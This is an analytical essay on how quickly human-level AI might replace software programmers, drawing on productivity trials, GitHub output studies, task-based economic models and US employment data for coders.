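Factory owners who switched to electric motors had to pay for new machines and often a new building, while the old ones still worked. A software team can change how it works without a new building. Unlike an electric motor, an AI can also suggest how to reorganise the team and do much of the work. The 40 years between Edison's first power stations and the productivity gains are therefore a good reason to doubt that every firm will change within months, but a poor estimate of how long the change will take.

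### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to programmers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing means designing and writing the code. Delivering includes testing, integration, maintenance and answering for the result. They think AI has already compressed most of the executing, but that deciding and delivering resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

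*AI and the ‘skinny hamburger, fat bun’ problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Narayanan's estimate that the middle layer is only about a third of the job. He thinks the outer layers may even be growing, because when code is easy to produce, it is easy to start projects and hard to keep up with checking them. Lichtenberg's main example is a team at Yahoo Finance that used to plan and release work in two-week cycles and now does both in a day. The team added more than 100 features to a new investing product in about two months. The team's head, George Leimer, says the main bottleneck is now delivery, including security checks and review.

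The Yahoo team's experience supports the sandwich model, since people still work at both ends of the process. But the team reorganised itself around AI far faster than factories adopted electric motors, though it was building a new product and had no old system to protect.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the outer layers will last. One is that there are always harder decisions to make. Once an AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can delegate it, so people gain an advantage only by moving on to harder ones. This argument holds only while people make the harder decisions better than AI does. A human-level AI would make them equally well, so the argument applies to today's agents but not to the AI that the months-long forecast assumes.

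They also say that AI is too unreliable for a team to release critical software without understanding it, which is surely true of current agents. But unreliability is a limit on AI's abilities, so this seems to conflict with their claim that such limits are not why the outer layers have resisted AI.

Their best argument is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, laws and policy even if the technical barriers disappear. Liability law and industry-specific rules already do much of this. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the lifting. Better AI would not refute the argument about accountability, because it depends on what people will allow. However, countries, industries and firms could choose differently.

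*Lab vs. Life* reduces the "normal technology" position to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people in charge of AI. Asking what happens after human-level AI arrives assumes that the prediction failed, so only the choice is left to slow automation.

The position has moved a little since 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and say that identifying a bottleneck is only the starting point. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make the trials faster. The same question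 applies to software approval, so even those who argue most strongly that adoption will lag don't regard the lag as constant.

### How fast coding agents have spread

Programmers took up AI very quickly. In a survey of 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025, 80% used generative AI regularly (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, 2025). *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a finding that 15–23% of mature open-source projects adopted coding agents within nine months of their becoming available. By February 2026, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

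The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week, though adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Businesses are also spending heavily on AI of every kind. By October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than eight times its 2025 level. *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reported in spring 2026 that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's index had adopted AI, and that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year.

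Counts of users can exaggerate how much has changed. *Lab vs. Life* cites a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Giray and colleagues found a similar gap inside firms. Many employers gave their programmers access to AI, but fewer offered training or clear policies, and most teams had no objective measure of whether it helped. Programmers can adopt a tool in an afternoon, and the evidence of fast adoption is mostly about them. Their employers take longer to change how software gets approved and released.

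### Why faster programmers need not make faster firms

Measuring how much AI speeds up even one programmer has been surprisingly hard. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them time.

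The tools have improved so much that this result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial and 4% less among the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals ranged from a large saving to a 9% slowdown, so neither result was conclusive.

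METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis, deliberately used assumptions that favoured AI and estimated a speed-up of 20%. The trial did not test the agents of late 2026, and its design would make it hard to test them, because the developers who rely most on AI are the most likely not to take part or to hold back tasks.

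Studies of finished software show more clearly what happens after the code is written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

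| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at almost every step towards software that a user could install. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing.

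The consequences are easier to see with numbers. Suppose that code (C) and human reviewing (R) matter equally and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the stage is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code and reviewing stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If reviewing doubles too, output doubles. The equal weights are an illustration, but similar weights give the same pattern. A company can keep buying better code-writing agents and gain almost nothing until it can review more code.

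The figures come mainly from public projects, whose volunteers may see no reason to release new versions more often, and they leave out the internal software of firms like banks. Demirer and colleagues also say that the bottleneck could ease if AI wrote code that needed less review or took over later stages.

But private firms report similar trouble. An organisation described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. An interviewee there was sure the tool was doing something, but could not say how much money the extra code was worth. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that by 2024 most developers expected AI to make them more productive, but a large industry survey found that their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably.

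Fixing low-quality code can also use up the time saved by writing it faster. *The Kitchen Loop* cites a study in which projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor added 281% more lines in the first month, but the boost had disappeared by the third. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and stayed high, leaving more work for whoever had to maintain the code.

### What holds organisations back

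Reviewing is only one of the delays. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees, about how they used AI in everyday production rather than in experiments. Seven companies used it only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as analysing logs or reviewing pull requests, and one had several agents working together. None let agents build complete software from a general goal. The researchers mostly recruited people who already knew about AI, so typical firms are probably further behind.

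Several companies had old or proprietary systems that models had little information about. At one, which used its own programming languages and hardware, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. But the agents relied on a searchable copy of the company's documents and code, which took a lot of work to keep up to date.

The knowledge that an agent needs is often scattered or unwritten. At these companies, requirements, designs, regulations and code were in separate places, and different people looked after each. An engineer at a firm that makes embedded software (software inside physical devices) thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". At the hospital group, the payroll office may know that one ward has always counted travel time as on-call time, though this isn't written down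 anywhere.

Some companies can't send their code or data outside their own premises because it is confidential, so they run models on their own computers that are smaller and less capable than those in the cloud. If the first human-level AI runs only in its developer's data centres, these companies can't start handing over their software work until there is a version they are allowed to use.

Safety rules are stricter still. A company in a regulated industry built a group of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions, but kept a person responsible for the final evaluation. Its engineers must document how a tool can fail before using it for safety work, and nobody can fully document a model that may answer the same question differently each time. The company with its own programming languages needs to be able to reproduce old results, so any outside supplier would have to keep old versions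 of its model available. That is difficult when an AI company replaces its model every two months.

Every company that gave agents limited tasks required a person to check that the results were right, and one safety-regulated company required two people for each code review. Tests can catch many mistakes, but the companies had no automatic way to check that a change did what people intended.

### Would human-level AI do the integration itself?

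People who expect rapid automation have a good reply to much of this list. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job. It would then resemble the skilled immigrant, who fits into an existing post. A human-level AI could read the old payroll code, interview the staff, discover the ward's custom about travel time and write it down. It could also keep the documentation up to date, the tedious work that slowed down the company with its own programming languages.

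The reply also weakens the evidence from GitHub. Releases rose by only 30% because people still reviewed the work. If the AI reviews as well as people do and the firm accepts its reviews, the formula above no longer has a fixed human term, and output can grow with computing power.

Some of the delay will also have passed before human-level AI arrives. A bank that already uses coding agents has signed a contract with an AI company, completed its security checks and connected the agents to its code. It could switch to a better model from the same supplier in days. Studies of adoption in 2025 and 2026 measured firms taking these steps for the first time, so they probably overstate the lag that would follow a later model.

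But the AI can't grant itself access or permission. Someone at the hospital group has to let it see the salaries of several thousand staff, and the more capable it is, the more carefully a sensible manager will consider what it could do with them.

Organisations would also need time to trust the AI. It might rewrite the payroll system overnight and check it against ten years of payslips by morning, but it couldn't test a new on-call rule on a real pay day until the end of the month. If the hospital group insisted on 12 pay days without errors before letting its last programmer go, the handover would take at least a year, however capable the AI was. Managers could shorten the trial, but they would be taking a risk they understand poorly to save a few salaries.

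### Could new firms displace slow ones?

The other reply is that customers will leave slow firms, so their slowness won't matter. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

Some evidence suggests that small, new organisations gain most from agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) counted agent-written pull requests per human participant over three months. High counts were concentrated in a small share of projects, particularly those with few people. The only company in the interview study that had several agents working together in production also had a single cloud platform and little old software. An AI-run start-up would have no old software and would not need to persuade a committee to use agents.

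Getting customers is harder. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. In either case, a firm that can make software for almost nothing still has to persuade somebody to use it. If a thousand AI-run suppliers offered the hospital group a payroll system next month, none would have a track record to help its managers choose.

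A human-level AI might also be good at selling, and might offer guarantees, free trials and help with moving data. That would quickly win over customers who can switch in an afternoon, such as people choosing a photo app. A hospital would still have to wait for its current contract to end.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers work at firms whose main business isn't software. To displace a bank's programmers by outcompeting the bank, an AI-run firm would have to get a banking licence and persuade people to move their savings. Better software might be a small part of what those customers wanted.

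### Which delays would remain

The delays differ in how far they depend on the AI's ability:

| Source of delay | Would greater ability remove it? |
|---|---|
| Old and proprietary systems | Mostly, because the AI could study and document the code |
| Scattered or unwritten knowledge | Mostly, if staff give it access and answer its questions |
| Too few people to review the work | Yes, where the firm accepts reviews by AI |
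| Confidentiality | Only partly, because the firm still needs a secure way to run the AI |
| Safety certification | Only partly, because the AI can prepare evidence but the regulator decides how long approval takes |
| Legal responsibility | No, because only lawmakers, courts and insurers can change who answers for mistakes |
| Contracts, budgets and trial periods | No, although managers can shorten them |

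Human-level ability would thus remove most of the delays that slow firms down today, and the remaining delays would vary widely between organisations. A start-up with a website and no sensitive data would face almost none of them, and could stop employing programmers within weeks of human-level AI if the AI were cheap enough. A bank would face several, but competition and high salaries give it reasons to hurry, so a year or two seems plausible. A pacemaker manufacturer would face all of them, and its regulator would have no competitors pushing it to move faster.

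Governments could also deliberately lengthen the lag by requiring a qualified person to approve certain software, or shorten it by accepting an AI's checks as evidence of safety. They could do either without further progress in AI.

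## Would programmers still be needed if AI did most of the work?

A law that requires a qualified person to approve certain software would leave one human task in a job that AI otherwise does alone. That task might require only a handful of programmers, or more programmers than are employed today, depending on how much it slows the rest of the work and how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

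### A job as a set of tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a set of tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes the best-known study of this kind, from 2023, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of roughly 19%. The study counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Many readers mistakenly take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of a job will disappear.

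Imas objects that such figures add up a job's tasks as if they were independent. In most jobs the worker has to get all of them right. Employers don't want a programmer whose code only partly works, for example.

A simple formula shows what happens when AI speeds up only some of the tasks. Suppose a share s of the working time goes on tasks that AI makes k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

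1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Say the hospital group's programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing and testing code, so s is 0.4. If AI did this work instantly, her week's work would still take 24 hours, so she would get about 1.7 times as much done, however good the AI was at coding. If AI took over 38 of the 40 hours (s = 0.95), she would get 20 times as much done.

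| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI unlimited in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 10 times | no limit |

If AI can do only 40% of a programmer's work, making it much faster hardly helps. Widening the range of tasks it can do helps far more, and each step increases her output more than the one before. At 95%, taking over one of the programmer's two remaining hours would double her output again. At 100%, human time no longer limits the speed, and the programmer is no longer needed.

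### Can more of one task make up for less of another?

The formula assumes that every change to the payroll system needs a fixed amount of design, code and checking. Real teams have some freedom to vary the mix. If code costs almost nothing, a team can build three versions of a payroll screen and let the staff choose, instead of spending a week finding out what they would like.

Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the tasks are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative cost of one task leads people to use about 5% more of it compared with the others. If σ is above 1, the tasks replace each other easily.

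*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole American economy. In their model, a person or a machine can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3), so the scarcest ones, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

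As evidence, they note that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though the amount of computing power in use has grown enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because extra computing soon loses its value when other things are scarce.

If AI did a set of tasks without limit, and those tasks had accounted for a share s of costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. The tasks that software now performs make up about 2% of the American economy, so doing them without limit would raise output by only about 1%. Doing half of all paid work without limit would raise output by 18%, since that work makes up about a third of the economy. These estimates depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating half of all paid work would raise output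 by 238%.

The paper's σ comes mainly from estimates of how easily machines replace workers across whole industries, so it is weak evidence about a software team. The paper is also preliminary, and its record of which tasks machines took over in the past comes from ChatGPT's answers. But it explains how a technology can be extremely good at something and still change total output very little.

### The O-ring model

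Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, look at quality instead of quantity. The title refers to Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product, much as the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker's output is the quality of each of her tasks multiplied together, and the quality of a task rises with the time she gives it. When a machine takes over a task at some fixed quality, she spends the time saved on her remaining tasks.

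Suppose the hospital's programmer divides her week equally among five tasks and does each at quality 1. If AI takes over m of them at quality θ, her output becomes

θᵐ × (5/(5−m))⁵⁻ᵐ

If AI does two of a worker's five tasks at quality 0.9, her output is multiplied by 0.81 × 4.63, or about 3.75. It rises even though the AI does both tasks worse than she did, because she now has two-thirds more time for each of the other three. The model overstates this focus effect, since few people do a task five times as well when they have five times as long. But the effect explains how automating part of a job can raise a worker's pay.

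Multiplying the qualities of the tasks implies a σ of 1. A programmer can make up for doing one task half as well by doing another twice as well, but cannot make up for a task whose quality is zero. This describes payroll software well, because a good design is worthless if the sums are wrong.

In the model, automating one task also changes the value of automating the next, so a firm may wait and then automate several at once, even if the technology has improved smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* adds that firms may delay because doing one task can make a worker better at a related one. A programmer may keep writing code that an agent could write because doing so teaches her the system whose changes she has to approve. Automating the first few of these related tasks then adds little to output, and automating the rest adds much more.

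### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the same kind of model to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person raised its researchers' total output. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helped only with coding, and that σ was 1. Under these assumptions, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

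The result barely changes if coding and other research work are better or worse substitutes:

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If σ is low, researchers have little use for more code, so they would produce eight times as much only if coding took almost no time, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, extra code is very useful and researchers now spend most of their time producing it, so their output per hour of coding has risen much less. The two effects nearly cancel out.

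If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Even instant coding would free only half of the researchers' time, letting them do twice as much of everything, including code. Kwa also thinks it implausible that researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

That conclusion depends on researchers dividing their time in whatever way most helps the research. If they write code because it has become fun, or because managers count it, the eightfold rise is much weaker evidence. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25, well below Kwa's minimum, but their figure describes the trade-off between code and the human effort at later stages, so both could be right. If 0.25 also applied within Anthropic, though, much of the new code would be nearly useless.

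Kwa takes that possibility seriously. In METR's early trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and colleagues at METR now generate code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Correcting for wordiness and for a smaller speed-up on the most important code brings the gain down to about twofold. One colleague guessed that after discounting wordy and low-value code, the real increase in code was closer to 2.5 times, which by Kwa's formula would make the gain only about 1.6 times. Kwa's own best guess for the gain is about 2.5 times. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, that would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

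These models give very different answers about a job that AI has mostly taken over. The table supposes that AI does its share of the work at unlimited speed:

| Model | Can one task stand in for another? | Output if AI does half the work | Output if AI does 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck formula | Not at all (σ = 0) | 2 times | 20 times |
| Jones and Tonetti | Only a little (σ = 0.3) | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
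| Kwa's formula at his lowest plausible σ | To some extent (σ = 0.5) | 4 times | 400 times |
| Kwa's formula at his central σ | Fairly well (σ = 1) | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti's figures are the lowest, even though their σ isn't, because they hold the amount of other work fixed. The other rows assume that people put all the time they save into their remaining tasks. A company that gives its programmers agents and then fills the free hours with meetings will be closer to the second row.

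### How much more software would people buy?

Whether more productive programmers would mean fewer programming jobs depends largely on how much more software customers would want. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new machine lets each of them make ten. The firm then needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but 20 if the lower price makes them want 200.

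Economists describe customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose programmers become A times as productive and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/A of what it was, so customers buy A^e times as much software. Each piece takes 1/A as much human work. The number of programmers therefore changes by a factor of

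A^e × 1/A = A^(e−1)

If AI doubles programmers' productivity and the price of software halves as a result, the number of programmers needed depends on e, the price elasticity of demand for software. If e is 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as much software, and the industry needs about 0.71 times as many programmers. If e is 1, customers buy twice as much, and the number of programmers stays the same. If e is 2, they buy four times as much, and the industry needs twice as many programmers. If software firms keep part of the saving as profit, prices fall by less, so sales rise by less and there are fewer jobs in every case than if firms passed on the whole saving.

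Recent American data suggest that e is above 1 for software. Bessen (2026), an economist at Boston University, calculates in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Total software output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. If higher productivity had caused all of that growth in output, e would be about 1.5, and doubling productivity would create about 40% more jobs. But e is probably lower, because firms would have bought more software anyway as they grew and moved more of their business online. Bessen describes the recent data as only suggestive.

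Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to show that demand can stop responding to lower prices. Machines cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth throughout the 19th century, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and employment in the mills grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century people had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much, and further automation reduced employment. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows that all three industries had many decades of rising employment alongside fast productivity growth.

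Some people think demand for software will never be satisfied. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so mechanised farming wiped out most farm jobs. The amount of software in the world, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Seldo (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, assumes that demand has no upper limit for at least the next ten years. Dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and many small businesses run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat and a person who remembers stuff".

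Those examples are good evidence that demand is far from satisfied, but little evidence that it is unlimited. A dentist, for instance, needs only one good website. Seldo also argues that developers would not earn so much if demand were limited, but high pay shows only that their skills are scarce at today's prices. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the long-run response of demand as an open empirical question. The app stores give some reason for doubt, since a large increase in the number of new apps has not increased their total use.

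Demand could well be elastic for the first doubling or two of productivity, but e can't stay at 2 until AI takes over the last human task. If e stayed at 2 while programmers became 20 times as productive, the industry would need 20 times as many of them, or about 38 million in the United States alone.

### When no human task is left

Elastic demand creates jobs only because each piece of software still takes some human work. Imas compares software with coal, whose consumption soared after steam engines became more efficient because people found many new uses for cheaper power. But if engineers had invented an engine that burned no coal, using more of those engines would not have increased coal consumption. Likewise, if a payroll system takes no human labour, making a thousand times as many would create no work for programmers.

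Bessen expects the flood of new software to keep creating jobs for the near future, because people have to design products and verify that they work. But he too says employment could fall if software needed no human labour.

The difference between automating almost all tasks and automating all of them is sharpest in Jones and Tonetti's model. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people must always do 5% of the economy's tasks, output stays finite however good the machines become, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at that 5%. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and teaching a kindergarten class, but not programming. A programmer whose tasks had all been automated would have to move to one of those jobs to benefit from the scarcity of that work.

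Critics of the model mostly dispute how soon AI will automate the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects earlier automation than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. Someone who expects human-level AI to do every cognitive task can accept the economists' equations and set s to 100%.

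Programmers' incomes could fall before AI does all the work, or hold up until then. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models workers' total income as the human share of tasks approaches zero. Income collapses if that share shrinks faster than the remaining human work gains in value. If the human share halved every year, the value of each remaining task would have to at least double every year to keep incomes from falling.

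The O-ring model shows how sudden the end could be. Suppose AI does four of the hospital programmer's five tasks, and she gives her whole week to the fifth, which she now does at quality 5. If the AI would do every task at quality θ, then having her do the fifth adds θ⁴ × (5 − θ) to the output:

| AI's quality on every task | What the programmer adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 205 |
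| 5 | 0 |

She is worth most to the hospital when the AI is at 80% of her level on the last task, and worth nothing once it catches up. These numbers ignore the cost of the AI, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. A reader of Imas's essay summed it up for office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* is more cautious about pay. It suggests that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the employer's alternative to the worker improves even as she contributes more.

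Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any other. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker still has 19 other tasks to do, the firm has to keep paying her, but if none remains, it saves her whole salary. AI companies can expect customers to pay more for the final skill than for any earlier one, so they have a reason to concentrate on it.

Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against mass replacement by today's agents, which still leave people a good deal to do. But human-level AI could do the bottleneck tasks too, so bottlenecks alone can't show that programmers would still be needed. They would be needed only if some tasks stayed with people for reasons other than ability.

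### Would people insist on a human?

Narayanan thinks the task model may miss something even about jobs today. Radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically, and he knows of no identified task at which they beat it, yet their numbers are growing. Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether people could split their own jobs into well-defined tasks and lose nothing. He suspects most would say no, and that other people's jobs look easier to split only because we know them less well. The growth in radiologists might mean that people contribute something no list of tasks captures, or it might equally mean that hospitals and regulators are slow to act on what AI can do.

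*The task is not the job*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, predicts which jobs will last by how cheaply an employer can separate their tasks. Jobs that are easy to split are weak bundles. Travel agents' work booking flights was a weak bundle, and their employment in the US is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain plan complicated trips, and their average earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. An accountant's job is a strong bundle, because the same person interprets the law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

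He gives three reasons why a bundle might stay together. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so a routine request can become delicate halfway through. Doing one task may make the worker better at another. And when a person and an AI produce something together, it can be hard to tell who is to blame for a mistake. The first two reasons apply to programming today. A query about one nurse's payslip can turn into a dispute about what the union agreement means, and passing the case between AI and programmer takes time. But both reasons depend on the AI being unable to do part of the work. An AI that could handle both the query and the dispute would not need to pass the case to a programmer.

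The need for someone to blame doesn't depend on how able an AI is. Garicano argues that organisations need people who can decide matters that no contract foresaw, and who can be sued, sacked or publicly blamed for the result. An AI can't be held accountable in these ways. He accepts that this might one day change, but points out that company registers, professional licences and courts took centuries to develop.

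Garicano is right that someone has to answer for payroll errors, but it need not be a programmer. If 300 nurses receive the wrong pay, they complain to the hospital, and the hospital can sue its software supplier, whether people or AI wrote the code. The supplier needs directors and insurance to take on that liability. A finance director already answers for buildings she couldn't design and drugs she couldn't make. Garicano expects accountability to preserve jobs for managers, but that would do little to protect the people they manage.

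Deciding what software should do looks more likely to remain a job for programmers. Seldo expects agents to take over writing, reviewing, maintaining and releasing code, and considers working out what customers want the most durable part of the job, followed by deciding what counts as good. The evidence for this is that nobody seems to have put agents to work on these two tasks yet, which may change. What a payroll office wants from its software will always have to come from the office itself, but a human-level AI could do the interviews, notice that two managers disagree and show them a working version of each idea.

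Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that payroll managers or lawyers will take over from software engineers in this way. The inventors of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL hoped their languages would let ordinary people program, but this never happened because the hard part was judgment, not syntax. That history is a poor guide to what would happen if AI had as much judgment as an engineer.

People might still prefer software with a human behind it. According to Garicano, an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel found that the premium people pay for exclusivity falls by half when a machine made the product. That should help tailors, chefs and musicians, but few people buy payroll software because it is exclusive. Trust matters more for software, since a hospital may want a supplier that will still exist next year and would suffer if it cheated. However, a company can have a reputation without employing programmers,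 just as an airline can without building aircraft.

Law is the most reliable of these protections, because it can require a qualified person regardless of what customers prefer or how good AI becomes. The bottleneck formula would then apply again. If a programmer took two hours to approve what used to be a 40-hour job, the speedup would be limited to 20 times, and with elastic demand that could leave a lot of work for programmers. But employers would have a strong incentive to cut the two hours to ten minutes, which would raise the limit to 240 times and make the approval a formality. Regulators can easily check that a programmer signed, but not that they reviewed the change carefully. To keep programmers meaningfully involved, a law would have to require something harder to fake, such as having the signer explain the change without the AI's help.

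## What has happened to programmers' jobs so far?

Most programmers have kept their jobs so far. The United States has more programmers than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though the number is now growing much more slowly. Employers have cut back mainly on hiring beginners. AI has done only part of programmers' work during this period, so the figures show how firms respond to partial automation.

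### Employment and job adverts

The most useful official figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used it to track "coders", meaning people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7% of American employment. Most are software and web developers, but the category also includes physicists.

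| Coders employed in | Growth a year before November 2022 | Growth a year since |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders | 6.1% | about zero |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Trouble in the industries that employ coders doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. Since late 2022 the actual number has fallen behind that estimate, and they put the loss of growth at about three percentage points a year. AI is an obvious candidate for what affected coders in particular, but any other shock that hit coders in every industry would look the same.

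American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A weak economy therefore does not explain what has happened to programmers' jobs.

Job adverts fell much further than employment and have partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. But software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, and senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, only 4.5% of software postings were for entry-level jobs, the lowest share of any sector compared by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

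Coding agents may have helped the recovery, since cheaper software can raise demand for the people who make it. The timing is weak evidence for this, because software postings had fallen further than most and so had more room to recover.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Job adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI can lead employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling. Partly for this reason, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

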